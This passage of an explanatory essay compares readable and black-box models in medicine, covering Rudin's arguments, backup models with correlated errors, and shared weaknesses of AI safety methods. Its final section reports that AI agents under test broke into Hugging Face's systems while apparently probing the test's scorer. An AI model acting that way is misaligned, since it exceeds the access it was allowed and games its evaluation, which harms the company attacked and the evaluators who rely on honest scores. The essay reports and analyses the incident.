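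| Delete a suspicious column and retrain | works unless other columns reveal the same information | the same for tables, but an X-ray has no column to delete |
| Read and change the weight on one feature | works, with care if features are correlated | no single weight holds the feature's effect |
| Calculate the worst effect of small input changes | exact, from the weights | the slope at one patient gives only an estimate |
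| Retrain with other seeds | unnecessary with a ridge penalty | necessary |

The middle claim is therefore true of only some checks. Unfortunately, the checks that don't carry over include the one that mattered most in the pneumonia project, where researchers found a problem they hadn't known to test for.

Methods for fixing failures carry over from linear models to deep networks better than methods for discovering them. Retraining only the last layer removed much of a network's reliance on backgrounds in bird photographs. But the researchers had to know that the background was the problem before they could balance the data for retraining.

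### Rudin's case for readable models

Rudin (2018), in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*, argues that hospitals and courts should use models that people can understand from the start. She opposes the common practice of using a black box and adding a second model or method to explain it.

She argues in part that black boxes are often no more accurate than simpler models on tables with meaningful columns. In her work on predicting failures in New York's electrical grid, the algorithms differed in performance by at most 1% on a fixed dataset. Understanding the models helped her team find errors in the data and false assumptions about it, and correcting these improved the predictions significantly.

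Rudin also offers a theoretical reason to expect accurate, readable models. When data are limited, many different models are often about equally accurate, and a large and varied set of them probably includes a readable one. The underspecification that makes networks with different seeds disagree may therefore also give the hospital a simple model to choose. Rudin presents this as a plausible theory that still needs support, and it doesn't provide a way to find the simple model.

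Rudin objects that explanations of a model must be wrong somewhere, because a perfectly accurate explanation would be the original model. They can also reproduce a model's predictions for the wrong reasons. The news organisation ProPublica fitted a linear model to the scores of COMPAS, a commercial program that American courts use to predict reoffending. The linear model used race, and ProPublica accused COMPAS of using it too. Rudin answers that COMPAS may use only age, criminal history and other factors that are correlated with race. Close agreement between a linear model and another model doesn't show that both use the same features.

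COMPAS also shows how complexity can lead to errors, because it needs more than 130 pieces of information about each person. If staff enter each one wrongly 1% of the time, 73% of forms will contain at least one mistake. Rudin reports that a model with three short rules, based on age, sex and past offences, was about as accurate as COMPAS on data from one Florida county. But COMPAS is weak evidence about deep networks, because experts designed it by hand and Rudin thinks it would be readable if its owner published it.

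Another of Rudin's examples closely resembles the hospital's situation. A neural network that detected pneumonia had learned to use the word "portable", which appeared on X-rays from portable machines. Rudin says this would never have gone unnoticed with an interpretable model, or even with an explained one. But by her own account, the researchers did notice it in their network. Such a rule can be hard to see in a deep network, but careful researchers sometimes find it.

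### Replies to Rudin

Some critics dispute her claim about accuracy. London (2019), in *Artificial Intelligence and Black-Box Medical Decisions*, writes that in many cases the most powerful methods are more accurate but give us less access to what they have learned. Selbæk and Hammer (2026), in *Evaluating Explanation Methods by the Predictors They Induce*, compare performance on 13 real datasets. Black boxes had an average AUC of 0.917, compared with 0.900 for an additive model with smooth curves and 0.883 for a linear model. Only one of the four kinds of black box was a neural network, so we can learn little about depth from these averages.

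A better readable model can sometimes close the gap. The additive model that Selbæk and Hammer used had no terms for pairs of features. Caruana and colleagues included such terms and obtained these AUCs on two medical tasks:

| Model | Death from pneumonia | Readmission within 30 days |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Logistic regression | 0.843 | 0.752 |
| Random forest | 0.846 | 0.767 |
| Boosted trees | 0.849 | 0.784 |
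| Additive model with pairs | 0.858 | 0.783 |

The additive model did as well as the boosted trees or better, but logistic regression did clearly worse on readmission. So Rudin's argument supports readable models in general more than linear ones. The readmission model had over 4,000 terms, though, so nobody could easily read all of it.

Selbæk and Hammer also defend the use of explanations for black-box models. They used SHAP, a method that divides each prediction among the features, and built a new predictor by adding up the typical contribution of each feature value. This predictor had an AUC of 0.895, nearly as high as the additive model's. They conclude that a black box with explanations keeps its accuracy and shows almost as much as a readable model would.

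That doesn't follow for rare failures. Their predictor adds up separate effects, so it leaves out interactions between features, which they believe account for the black boxes' remaining advantage. Suppose the hospital's network relies on the portable machine only for patients under 50, who are 10% of the total. For them, a portable X-ray raises the score by 3, which multiplies the odds of pneumonia by 20. Averaged over all patients, it raises the score by only 0.3, which multiplies the odds by 1.35. A doctor who saw only the average would probably think the machine hardly mattered.

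A more practical objection is that readable models can be harder to build. Rudin concedes that they can take much more computation and expertise, and that many organisations lack the right analysts. *Black Boxes in Black Hole Imaging* (2026) likewise notes that matching a black box's accuracy takes significant knowledge of the subject. Rudin replies that in high-stakes decisions, avoiding a flawed model is worth the analysts' time. This is convincing for a national screening programme, but less so for a small hospital that can't hire the analysts.

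How much readability matters also depends on who makes the final decision. In a 2025 review of the debate in medicine, Blackman finds a compelling case against black boxes that act on their own, but not against every unexplained medical system. A doctor would probably overrule advice to send home a patient with severe asthma. But doctors can only correct mistakes they recognize, and many hidden rules would affect less familiar conditions.

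Rudin proposes that anyone who introduces a black-box model should report how accurate readable models are on the same task. This modest requirement could help in either case. The hospital could meet it by testing a regression, an additive model and its network on the same patients, which would also provide the comparisons with plain linear models that most recent studies of tabular data lack.

### Is the network riskier?

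Rejecting a network can also do harm. On the pneumonia dataset, the networks had an AUC of 0.86 and logistic regression 0.77, which means that the regression wrongly ranked 23% of pairs of one patient who died and one who survived, compared with 14% for the networks. If doctors had used these rankings to decide whom to admit, the regression could have sent home more people who needed treatment. Nobody measured whether the networks' hidden rules would have done more or less harm than that.

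The hospital can at least estimate how many patients a hidden rule would have to affect before the network did worse than the regression. Suppose that in an ordinary test the regression misdiagnoses 100 of every 1,000 patients and the network misdiagnoses 50. If the test missed a dangerous rule that affects 1% of patients, the rule could add at most 10 errors per 1,000, and the network would still make fewer errors than the regression. A rule that affects 10% of patients could add up to 100, enough for the network to make more errors than the regression.

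Counting errors isn't enough to compare the risks, because the extra errors would all fall on one group, and wrongly sending someone home can be much worse than an unnecessary night in hospital. The strongest claim, that the network is no riskier than the regression, therefore needs evidence about the network's own errors and the harm they cause, and showing that the two models share failures is no substitute.

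### A simple model as a backup

The hospital could keep the old regression and ask a doctor to recheck every patient on whom the two models disagree. This would work less well if the models make the same errors, because the doctor would not recheck patients on whom they agree.

Suppose the network misdiagnoses 5% of patients and the regression 10%. If their errors are independent, both are wrong on 0.05 × 0.10, or 0.5%, of patients. More generally, for error rates e₁ and e₂ and error consistency κ, the share that both get wrong is

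e₁e₂ + κ · (e₁ + e₂ − 2e₁e₂)/2

With a kappa of 0.4, this is 0.005 + 0.4 × 0.07 = 0.033, or 3.3%. Here is what it means for 1,000 patients:

| Kappa | Both models wrong | Network errors that the regression exposes | Patients to recheck |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 5 | 45 | 140 |
| 0.2 | 19 | 31 | 112 |
| 0.4 | 33 | 17 | 84 |
| 0.64 | 50 | 0 | 50 |

At a kappa of 0.4, the regression catches about a third of the network's errors instead of nine-tenths. It is still useful, since rechecking 84 random patients would find only about 4 of the errors. At 0.64, the highest kappa possible with these error rates, the regression is wrong whenever the network is, so the doctor rechecks 50 patients and finds only the regression's mistakes.

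A less accurate backup can be the better choice. A model that misdiagnoses 15% of patients, but whose errors are independent of the network's, would expose 42 or 43 of the network's 50 errors, though the doctor would have to recheck 185 patients. The hospital might get such a model by using different measurements. For example, if the network reads X-rays, the backup could use only blood tests.

Agreement can also be most misleading after a shift. In the earlier example, where the link between X-ray timing and illness reversed, the regression and a well-trained network would both be wrong on about 36% of patients, mostly the same ones. Because the models would still agree, the doctor would have hardly any cases to recheck.

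In *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective*, Dung and Mai (2026) apply the same reasoning to methods for keeping advanced AI systems from causing harm. If ten safety methods each have a 10% chance of failing, the chance that all ten fail is one in ten billion when their failures are independent, but 10% when they always fail together.

Even a rare shared weakness can account for most of the chance that every method fails. Suppose there is a 1% chance of conditions that make all ten methods fail, and their failures are otherwise independent. The chance that all ten fail is then about 1%, which is 100 million times what it would be if their failures were fully independent. Adding an eleventh method with the same weakness would hardly reduce it.

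Dung and Mai compared seven methods and seven conditions under which they might fail. Three of the methods, which train a system on human ratings, another AI's ratings or a weaker supervisor's labels, fit easily into current training and had nearly the same weaknesses. Six of the seven methods could fail if a system behaved well in training but generalised dangerously to new situations, which is much like a failure under distribution shift. Dung and Mai therefore recommend more research on methods with different weaknesses, even if those methods are less reliable individually.

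They took no measurements, and their judgements mostly record whether a weakness is present or absent, so nobody can calculate the probability of joint failure from them. However, language models tend to choose the same wrong answers, which is some evidence of shared errors in practice. Using one language model to check another may therefore give less protection than their separate error rates suggest.

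### Systems that can act on the test

The comparison with linear models does not hold for AI agents, which carry out a series of actions, such as running programs or using the internet. In July 2026, OpenAI's agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, during a test of their cybersecurity skills. OpenAI described the episode in August in its *OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident Technical Report*. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, also investigated, and reported the same month that about 700 of roughly 1,200 agents had joined the attack and that they seemed to be mainly trying to find out how the test's scorer worked.

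A linear model can score well for a bad reason, as the hospital's regression does when it relies on the portable machine. But it can't investigate how the hospital calculates the score or interfere with the calculation. The checks in the earlier table all assume that the model can't influence the test, and the theory of linear models doesn't show how to test a system that can.

Depth alone doesn't create this problem. The hospital's network only turns a patient's record into a probability, so it can't interfere with its test either. The risk would arise if the hospital let a system built on a deep network order tests, edit records or search the hospital's computers.
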